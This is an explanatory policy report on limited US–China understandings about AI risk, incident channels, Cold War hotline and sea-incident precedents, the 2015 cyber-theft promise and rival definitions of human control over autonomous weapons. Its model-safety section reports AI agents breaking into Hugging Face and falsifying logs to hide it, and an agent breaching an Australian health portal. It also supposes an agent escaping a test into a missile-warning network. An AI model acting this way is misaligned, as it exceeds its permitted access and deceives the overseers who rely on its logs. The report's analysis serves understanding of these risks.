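# Limited US–China understandings on AI safety, cyber incidents and human control of military systems

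## What the two governments have agreed, and the terms needed to read it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments seek technology leadership, meaning the lead in advanced AI and the chips it runs on. Since November 2023 they have also reached a few narrow understandings about AI's dangers, covering talks on risk, human control over nuclear weapons, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, most recently, human involvement in major military actions. None is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

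On Monday 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. President Donald Trump was then heading to Asia to meet President Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. They met in Shenzhen on Thursday. On Friday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back from the trip, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department said that Bessent's department, the Treasury, and the White House National Security Council had directed the writing of the chip rule.

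The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, but Bessent said their military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead, because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees less room for agreement. On a panel reported by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this kind of competition complicates any talks on cooperation. The modest results of the two presidents' September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

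Both views can be right, because Bessent was speaking of a single pledge that requires neither side to give up chips or models, while McGuire was speaking of how many such pledges the two sides can make.

### The understandings since 2023

| Date | Place | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Woodside, California | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | Leaders' agreement, in both sides' accounts |
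| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | AI risk and governance | One meeting of officials, no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Leaders' statement, in both sides' accounts |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Government talks on AI | Leaders' agreement to start talks |
| September 2026 | Washington | AI Dialogue and incident channel | Separate announcements by the two governments |
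| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military actions | US Treasury secretary's account |

The 2023 and 2024 entries date from President Joe Biden's time in office, and the 2026 entries from Trump's. The talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in Beijing were to be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments made public statements about the incident channel on 26 September.

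### The terms

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed one text, the US Senate consented to it, and each side had to destroy a whole class of missiles while the other's inspectors watched. An understanding, as used in the table, is a commitment that leaders or officials state without a signed text, Senate consent or inspections. The incident channel is an understanding, so either government could drop it without breaking any law. The White House's fact sheet on the September summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), covers the channel in a single sentence, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026): the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication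 channel for SI incidents".

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", which American officials in late 2026 use to mean AI of every kind. Their "SI Dialogue" is the AI Dialogue in the table, and an "SI incident" is an AI incident. Trump prefers the term because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all US documents will use the new term. AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

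Much of what outsiders know about these understandings comes from readouts, which are meeting summaries that a government writes alone and publishes. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the readout by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the Beijing talks on 14 May, probably opens differently than an American version would have. It starts with Xi asking whether the two countries can overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up at war.

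Accounts can differ in substance as well as emphasis. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's view that the two sides should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Both Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) carried the remark. Bessent spoke of military operations, whereas Xi's remark is about AI in general and doesn't mention weapons. Xi was also describing what the two countries should do, rather than what they had agreed.

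Arms control limits or removes weapons, as the 1987 treaty did. A confidence-building measure lowers the chance that one side misreads the other, without limiting weapons or technology. In 1988, for example, Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that radar crews on the other side would know the launch was a test. McGuire had doubts about what the two countries can agree on, but he thought dialogue on AI could serve as a confidence-building measure.

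The distinction matters because arms control depends much more on verification, the means by which one party checks that the other keeps its word. A government that gives up missiles wants to count its rival's. An agreement to give notice of launches needs less checking, since radar would detect an unannounced launch anyway. The Shenzhen understanding falls between the two. It resembles arms control because it would restrict what armed forces may do with their software, but nobody has publicly proposed a way to verify it. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

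Official talks, which diplomats call "track one", are between people who can commit their governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported one example, in which Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend before the September summit and concentrated on creating the incident channel. In unofficial talks, or "track two", scholars, scientists and retired officials meet without authority to promise anything. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing held such meetings on AI and national security from 2019. A professor at these meetings can suggest an idea that a serving diplomat could not, because nobody will take it for a concession. A text from such a meeting does not commit any army or ministry until officials adopt it.

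Human control is the requirement that people, not software, make a given decision or be able to stop it. How much control a person has depends on how engineers and commanders set up the system. A ship's missile defence, for example, could be set up in three ways. With a "human in the loop", the software detects an incoming missile and proposes a shot, but fires only if an officer orders it. With a "human on the loop", the software announces the shot and fires after a few seconds unless the officer cancels it. With a "human out of the loop", no officer is involved, and the software fires and records what it did.

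If the officer is asleep, swamped with alarms or cut off by jamming, a defence that needs approval does not fire, while one that only allows a veto fires anyway. The second and third arrangements are both autonomous weapon systems because, once someone has activated them, they select and attack targets without further action by a person.

Bessent used the word "involved", which could describe either an officer who approves an action or one who can only cancel it. The word also doesn't specify which decision the person has to be involved in. For example, a president who orders an air campaign is involved in launching it, even if software then picks every target.

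Export controls, part of the contest over technology, are here the American rules that limit which chips, tools and remote computing services Chinese buyers may obtain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes them, has said its October 2022 and October 2023 rules aim to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". For example, Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy, and that they needed a licence for it. He added that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips, an effort in which he thought it was "probably many years behind".

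The rule of 16 November covers more than sales, because a company that cannot buy a chip can sometimes rent time on one. A data centre anywhere in the world may now need an American licence for its chips if it provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, Global Times reported. Unlike everything in the table, the rule is binding law. The US government can enforce it against companies, but neither government has a comparable way to enforce what Bessent described on television four days later.

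### The harms that the talks aim to prevent

Officials and journalists use "AI safety" or "AI risk" for at least three subjects: the safety of advanced models, cyber incidents, and military autonomy. Each involves a different harm, and an agreement that helps with one may not help with another.

The safety of advanced models concerns systems that do things their developers did not intend. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. These agents also tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting summarised by VOA. The harm here is that a developer loses control of its own system. This can happen without any foreign government's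 involvement, and most remedies are domestic, such as rules on how companies test and contain their models.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. The AI Dialogue exists for this kind of exchange of information. It requires little of either side, so the two governments can easily hold it without changing anything in any laboratory.

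A cyber incident is an intrusion into someone's computers or a disruption of them. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, distinguishes deliberate attacks involving AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during research. Her colleague Kyle Chan gave VOA an example of an accident, in which an AI-driven cyberattack that nobody ordered shuts down a hospital. Such an attack could also be misread. If the hospital were in Shanghai and investigators traced the attack to servers in California, officials in Beijing would have to judge, perhaps within hours, whether the cause was a runaway program or an act of the US government. A wrong guess could bring retaliation for something nobody in Washington had done or known about.

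The two governments could use the incident channel to clear up an accident involving an AI agent. Such a case is no longer far-fetched, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify. The channel would help much less with deliberate attacks of the kind Bessent alleged Chinese models assist, because a government that ordered an attack has little reason to report it.

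Military autonomy differs from both in that it can cause harm without any malfunction. The danger is that software starts or widens a fight before any person has weighed the evidence. An armed, uncrewed patrol boat might classify a foreign coastguard ship as hostile and open fire while following its rules of engagement exactly. Better laboratory testing might not prevent this, and a call afterwards would come too late for the crew. As a remedy, the two governments have discussed keeping a person in the decision. At Lima that meant the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in Bessent's account of Shenzhen it means major military actions more broadly. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported, which could help contain a clash whether or not AI played a part.

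One event can fall under all three subjects. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and entered a missile-warning network, that would be both a failure of model safety and a cyber incident, and the officers on duty might mistake it for the start of an attack. Such a network is part of nuclear command and control, the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a country receives warning of a nuclear attack and orders and releases its own weapons. Sisson told VOA that if an incident involved nuclear command and control, or similarly important infrastructure, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

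## Hotlines, rules at sea and the 2015 cyber agreement

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and letters between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. Eight months later the two countries signed an agreement to set up a direct line between their leaders. By 1972 they had added agreements on nuclear accidents and on encounters at sea. These were signed texts, unlike the US–China understandings since 2023, but like those understandings they did not limit the weapons either side could build.

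### What Washington and Moscow agreed

The US–Soviet hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 made each government responsible for keeping the line working on its own territory and for getting messages promptly to its leader. The line carried typed messages by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The American negotiators wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but saw no need to list in advance every situation in which a leader might use it.

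Both governments had included faster communication in their disarmament proposals earlier in 1962, but the Soviet Union treated it as inseparable from the rest of its disarmament programme. This linkage, which made progress on one issue depend on concessions on another, meant there could be no hotline without a disarmament treaty, and the two sides were nowhere near one. After the Cuban crisis the Americans argued that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and in 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline alone.

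The US–Soviet hotline didn't require either side to limit its weapons. By common estimates, the Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The hotline didn't require much trust either, since a leader could check a reassuring message against his own radar and spies. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean so that Moscow would not misread them. President Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against disrupting the US election with hackers, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a war, but the two governments valued it enough to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

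In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on what to tell each other if something went wrong with a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but the two sides signed it eight months before they settled any limits on missiles. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to try to make its own weapon harmless. Each also promised to give notice if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile launch that would leave its own territory in the direction of the other.

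The agreement didn't provide for inspectors. Each side had to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental launch, but only "as it deems necessary", so Moscow could not demand to see how American crews guarded their launch keys. The promise to report interference with warning systems is the closest Cold War equivalent to a promise to report AI incidents, since an uncontrolled AI agent in a warning network could interfere in the same way.

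Encounters at sea were a more everyday danger. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, and ships and aircraft on both sides made threatening runs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 barred commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects at them, shining lights at their bridges or performing aerobatics above them. Ships watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance. The two sides passed information about incidents through naval attachés in each other's capitals and met every year to review how the rules were working.

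None of this affected how many ships either navy had or what weapons they carried. Naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the speed to their practical approach and to their avoiding political attention. The much larger Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed at the same summit, helped by overshadowing their work, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* notes.

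According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents at sea had become much rarer since the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. This was one official's judgement, but Lehman was building a 600-ship navy to fight the Soviet Union and had little reason to overstate the agreement's success. Other governments copied the idea, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. American and Russian delegations celebrated the US–Soviet agreement's fortieth anniversary together in 2012. In 2022, with Russia at war in Ukraine, a staff historian writing in the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* expected no similar celebration.

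### Military lines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed a maritime safety agreement in January 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It set up consultations in which officers from the two sides would discuss safety. Unlike the 1972 agreement, it had no rules on what a captain or pilot must not do.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American officials spent the first hours trying to find anyone in Beijing who would take their calls.

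In 2008 the two ministries agreed on a secure telephone link, although a call could take place only if the receiving ministry accepted the request. In November 2014 they signed two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. They added annexes on air-to-air encounters and crisis communications in September 2015.

The two governments described the next steps differently. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) said Washington's priority was an arrangement for the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, which the Soviet Union had accepted in part in 1971. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) mentions further annexes but not missile launches. The two countries still had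 no such arrangement in September 2024, when China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, though Beijing gave Washington some notice of that launch.

The lines have often failed when relations were at their worst. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's senior official for the region, complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung in an empty room the few times Americans tried it. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, in August 2022, China responded by cancelling talks between military commanders, the defence policy talks and the maritime consultations dating from 1998.

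In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers the same day. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. High-level military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi met in California that November, and crisis communications were still on the agenda at the September 2026 summit.

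Beijing's main objection is that crisis lines make American patrols near China safer and therefore more likely. Chinese officials have compared the lines to seat belts for a driver who intends to speed. At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Defence Minister Li Shangfu argued that accidents would not happen if foreign warships and aircraft stayed away from the waters and airspace around China. Beijing also uses contact between the two militaries as a signal. If it had kept talking normally after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it would have had one less way to show anger without using force.

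The objection makes more sense for China than it would have for the Soviet Union. Soviet and American fleets followed each other around the world, so a rule against mock attacks protected both similarly. Most dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China and few happen near the United States, so to Beijing, rules for safe encounters look like a service to the American navy. But the only person killed in the 2001 collision was Chinese, so China's crews also stand to gain from them.

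### The promise about commercial theft

China was more forthcoming about hacking in 2015, after two years of pressure from Washington. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, traced years of theft from Western firms to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged employees of a foreign government with commercial hacking. Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers in April 2015. On 16 September, just over a week before Xi's state visit, he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

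On 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement whose central promise was that neither government would carry out or "knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking. Trade secrets and other confidential business information counted as intellectual property. The promise applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each government published it in its own list of results from the visit, with the same English wording, which gives it a firmer basis than separate accounts of a conversation would have.

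Whether the promise forbids a theft depends on the theft's purpose. Suppose hackers working for the Chinese government copy the design of an American jet engine. China has broken the promise if they pass the design to a state-owned company to help it compete with Boeing, but not if they pass it to the Chinese air force for military use. Earlier in 2015, the US government had discovered that records on about 21.5 million people had been stolen from its personnel office, a theft that American officials linked to China. The records were very useful to a spy service, and the September promise would not have forbidden their theft.

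The word "knowingly" leaves another gap, because a government can say it didn't know what its contractors were doing. This problem has grown since 2015. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains used by a hacking contractor in Nanjing. The department said the contractor's customers included China's civilian intelligence service, its health ministry and its army. Antena 3's *Atac cibernetic masiv în SUA*, a Romanian report on the case, quoted Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne as saying the number of firms offering niche hacking services had exploded over the past decade.

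At the news conference, Xi's promise, as his interpreter put it, was broader than Obama's. Xi said that neither government would take part in online theft of intellectual property, and he didn't mention commercial purposes (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Obama kept to the commercial wording and said that the United States did not carry out economic espionage for commercial gain. If that was true, the promise required no change from Washington and asked Beijing to stop something it had been doing, or at least tolerating. Neither president called the promise a trade for holding back sanctions. Obama said that the question was "are words followed by actions?" and that he would still use sanctions if necessary.

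Under the agreement, each government also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help investigating malicious activity online. Ministers would meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that to review how well this was working. The talks would include police, justice and security officials from both countries, among them officials from China's Ministry of State Security, which itself conducts espionage. The hotline attached to these talks had a narrower purpose than the 1963 hotline. It was for raising a problem with more senior officials, for example if the FBI thought that Chinese police were ignoring its request for server records. Ministers met three times by the end of 2016. In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the talks with a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which soon lapsed.

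### Whether China kept its word

The best public numbers come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye followed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting the Chinese state. It counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network remotely. Of the 262 compromises it found, 182 hit organisations in the United States and the rest hit organisations in 25 other countries.

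The number of intrusions FireEye recorded fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye's researchers tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

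The agreement may have helped to keep activity low, but it cannot have started the decline. FireEye found that the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment during it.

FireEye offered several other explanations for the decline. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state computers for private jobs. Public exposure had also made the hacking more embarrassing. The decline began soon after the charges against the five officers in May 2014, which suggests that American pressure mattered. But Xi was carrying out his reforms in the same months, and it is impossible to tell from FireEye's count how much each contributed.

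Some of the hackers may have gone elsewhere. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that one group seemed to have ended a series of attacks on the American energy sector and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. A security company may also miss intruders who have become more careful. FireEye's figures came from its own customers and equipment. It thought they gave a reasonable picture, but it described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused".

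It is hard to tell whether the intrusions that continued violated the wording of the promise. In one case, hackers who had broken into an American technology company gathered files on navigation software, which could help a commercial competitor or guide a missile. FireEye's analysts acknowledged that in such cases they could not tell commercial theft from military spying without knowing who used the data. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or chemicals for producing them, but the analysts did not see them take any data.

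By 2018 the US government was openly accusing China of breaking the agreement. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said Chinese hacking had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies in the United States, and alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the alleged thefts violated China's 2015 promise. Beijing denied the charges.

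China may have kept its promise for a while and then given it up as relations soured, with the two countries in a trade war by the middle of 2018. Or the theft may never have really stopped, and intelligence officers who were harder to catch may have taken over from the army. The December charges at least partly support the second explanation, because prosecutors alleged that the men's hacking ran from 2006 to 2018, including the years when China seemed to be complying. Both explanations are compatible with a real fall in the most conspicuous kind of theft around 2015 and 2016. That would still be a useful result for a promise without inspections, but the United States was also threatening sanctions and prosecuting officers.

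### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The hacking that most worries American officials today targets infrastructure rather than trade secrets. Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group that the US government links to the Chinese state, breaks into water utilities, ports, power companies and similar systems, but steals little of commercial value. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 study by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes China's aim as keeping dormant access to such systems, which it could use for leverage in peacetime and for disruption in a war. In a war over Taiwan, for instance, Chinese hackers might cut power to an American port that was loading ships for the Pacific.

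Salt Typhoon, which US officials also link to China, broke into American telephone companies and obtained US officials' calls and text messages, an act of traditional state espionage.

The 2015 promise covers neither group, because it forbids only theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement came closest to addressing infrastructure when both governments welcomed a July 2015 United Nations report, which recommended that states not damage another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law. The recommendation was voluntary, and hackers who have access to a water utility's network but have not interfered with its pumps have not yet damaged anything.

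American and Chinese officials discussed the intrusions at a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Four months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, had indicated that the infrastructure hacks resulted from American military support for Taiwan (cited in Paganini, 2025, *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*). According to Taiwan News, a former US official said the Americans in the room took this as "a tacit admission and a warning to the US about Taiwan". The two sides also discussed Salt Typhoon, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*.

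Headlines such as SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* made the remarks sound more definite than they were. The Journal itself called them "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", as quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. All these accounts rely on the Journal's report, which cited unnamed sources. China still publicly denies such hacking. When the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had apparently broken into the email of staff on several House committees, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusation baseless, according to Mail.ru's Russian-language report *Посольство Китая в США опровергло обвинения в кибератаке КНР на Конгресс*.

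If Wang's remarks were an admission, they did not lead to restraint. The FBI disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's networks of hijacked routers in early 2024, but the group built another, according to *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Researchers traced the new operation over three years. The group had entered hundreds of critical infrastructure networks by constantly changing the hijacked devices it worked through, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

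Trump raised the attacks on American infrastructure with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he told reporters that Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said, according to Latin Post's *Trump Acknowledges U.S. Cyber Operations Against China* (2026). His remark helps explain why the two governments have not extended the 2015 promise to infrastructure or spying. Obama could promise to avoid commercial theft because, by his account, the United States did not practise it. If Trump is right, a promise to stay out of each other's networks altogether would require both governments to stop operations they already conduct.

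## What each government means by human control of weapons

The US Defense Department has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. China has not published one for its own forces and has set out its position mainly in papers for United Nations talks in Geneva. Both governments want people to keep some role in the use of force. The American rules depend mostly on who chose the target, while the Chinese papers put more weight on whether anyone can stop the weapon, so some weapons meet one standard but not the other.

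### The American directive

The 25 January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. For example, a gun that shoots down rockets has only seconds to fire, so people exercise their judgment in deciding where to place it and when to switch it on. In a planned strike on a parked aircraft, someone has time to check the target.

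The directive sorts weapons by who selects their targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select its own, and it counts as "operator-supervised" if a person can step in and stop it. Choosing a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, counts as selecting a target, but telling the weapon to attack a certain model of tank does not.

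Most US autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. In the second, they look for evidence, including tests against an enemy who is trying to fool the weapon, and for proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the targets requires a new review.

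Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or drones, as long as those systems fire at objects rather than people. The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons at all, so it wouldn't cover an AI agent built to break into foreign networks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

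The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't forbid any type of weapon outright. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version didn't change either point. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

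Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. According to Just Security, the natural reading is that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has never directly said so.

### The revision that Trump ordered

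In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to update the directive. Officials were still working on it in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of Washington Post reporting.

The memorandum gives some idea of where the revision may go. It requires national security AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human "on the loop", who can only veto its actions, would meet that definition. The memorandum also accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries.

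The armed forces' guidance on choosing targets has moved the same way. A revision approved in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them today. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces do.

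The Pentagon replied that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI did not select or strike targets autonomously. It was describing present practice, so the reply doesn't contradict guidance about the future. The reply also described stricter human control than the directive requires, since the directive would allow an autonomous weapon that passed its reviews.

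The directive is also limited to weapon systems. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to help commanders with targeting. Suppose such software ranks 300 possible targets overnight and an officer approves the top 50 the next morning. The missiles that hit them would count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected every target, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each. Just Security suggested that the revised directive should cover this use of AI.

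### What China would ban

China's position took shape in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In April 2018 its delegation called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and made clear that the ban would not cover their development. Its working paper argued that such weapons could make wars cheaper for the countries using them, and so more frequent. The paper listed five features, and China used them again in July 2022 to define an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

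- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's 2022 paper does not state plainly whether a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If all five are required, hardly any real weapon would qualify. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might kill their own soldiers, so China would give up very little by banning it. It is also convenient for China that the ban would cover only use, since Chinese companies could go on designing and building such weapons.

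The same paper described a second category, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which governments would regulate rather than ban. These weapons may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. This category covers weapons that armies actually want. On its face, the suspension requirement is stricter than anything in the American directive.

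In December 2021 China submitted a broader paper on military AI. It urged governments, especially those of major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It also said that humans must bear final responsibility for the use of military AI, and that weapons should remain under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. China asked all countries for restraint, but the United States had more to lose from it because it was ahead in AI. Trump's 2026 memorandum takes the opposite view of military advantage.

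A foreign government would have trouble finding out whether the Chinese army follows any of this. China has not published an equivalent of the American review rules, which specify the officials who must sign and what they must check. The American rules are public, although outsiders can learn little about the results of the reviews.

### A drone swarm under both definitions

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. If an officer chose that formation and the drones attack it, the swarm is semi-autonomous under the American directive and needs no senior review. It is also not unacceptable to China, because a person took part in the decision.

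By the time the drones arrive, though, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search the area for them one by one, but it is unclear whether that would still count as attacking the group the officer picked. If it doesn't, the swarm is choosing its own targets and should have gone through senior review. Under the Chinese paper, the scattering matters little as long as the officer can still call the drones back.

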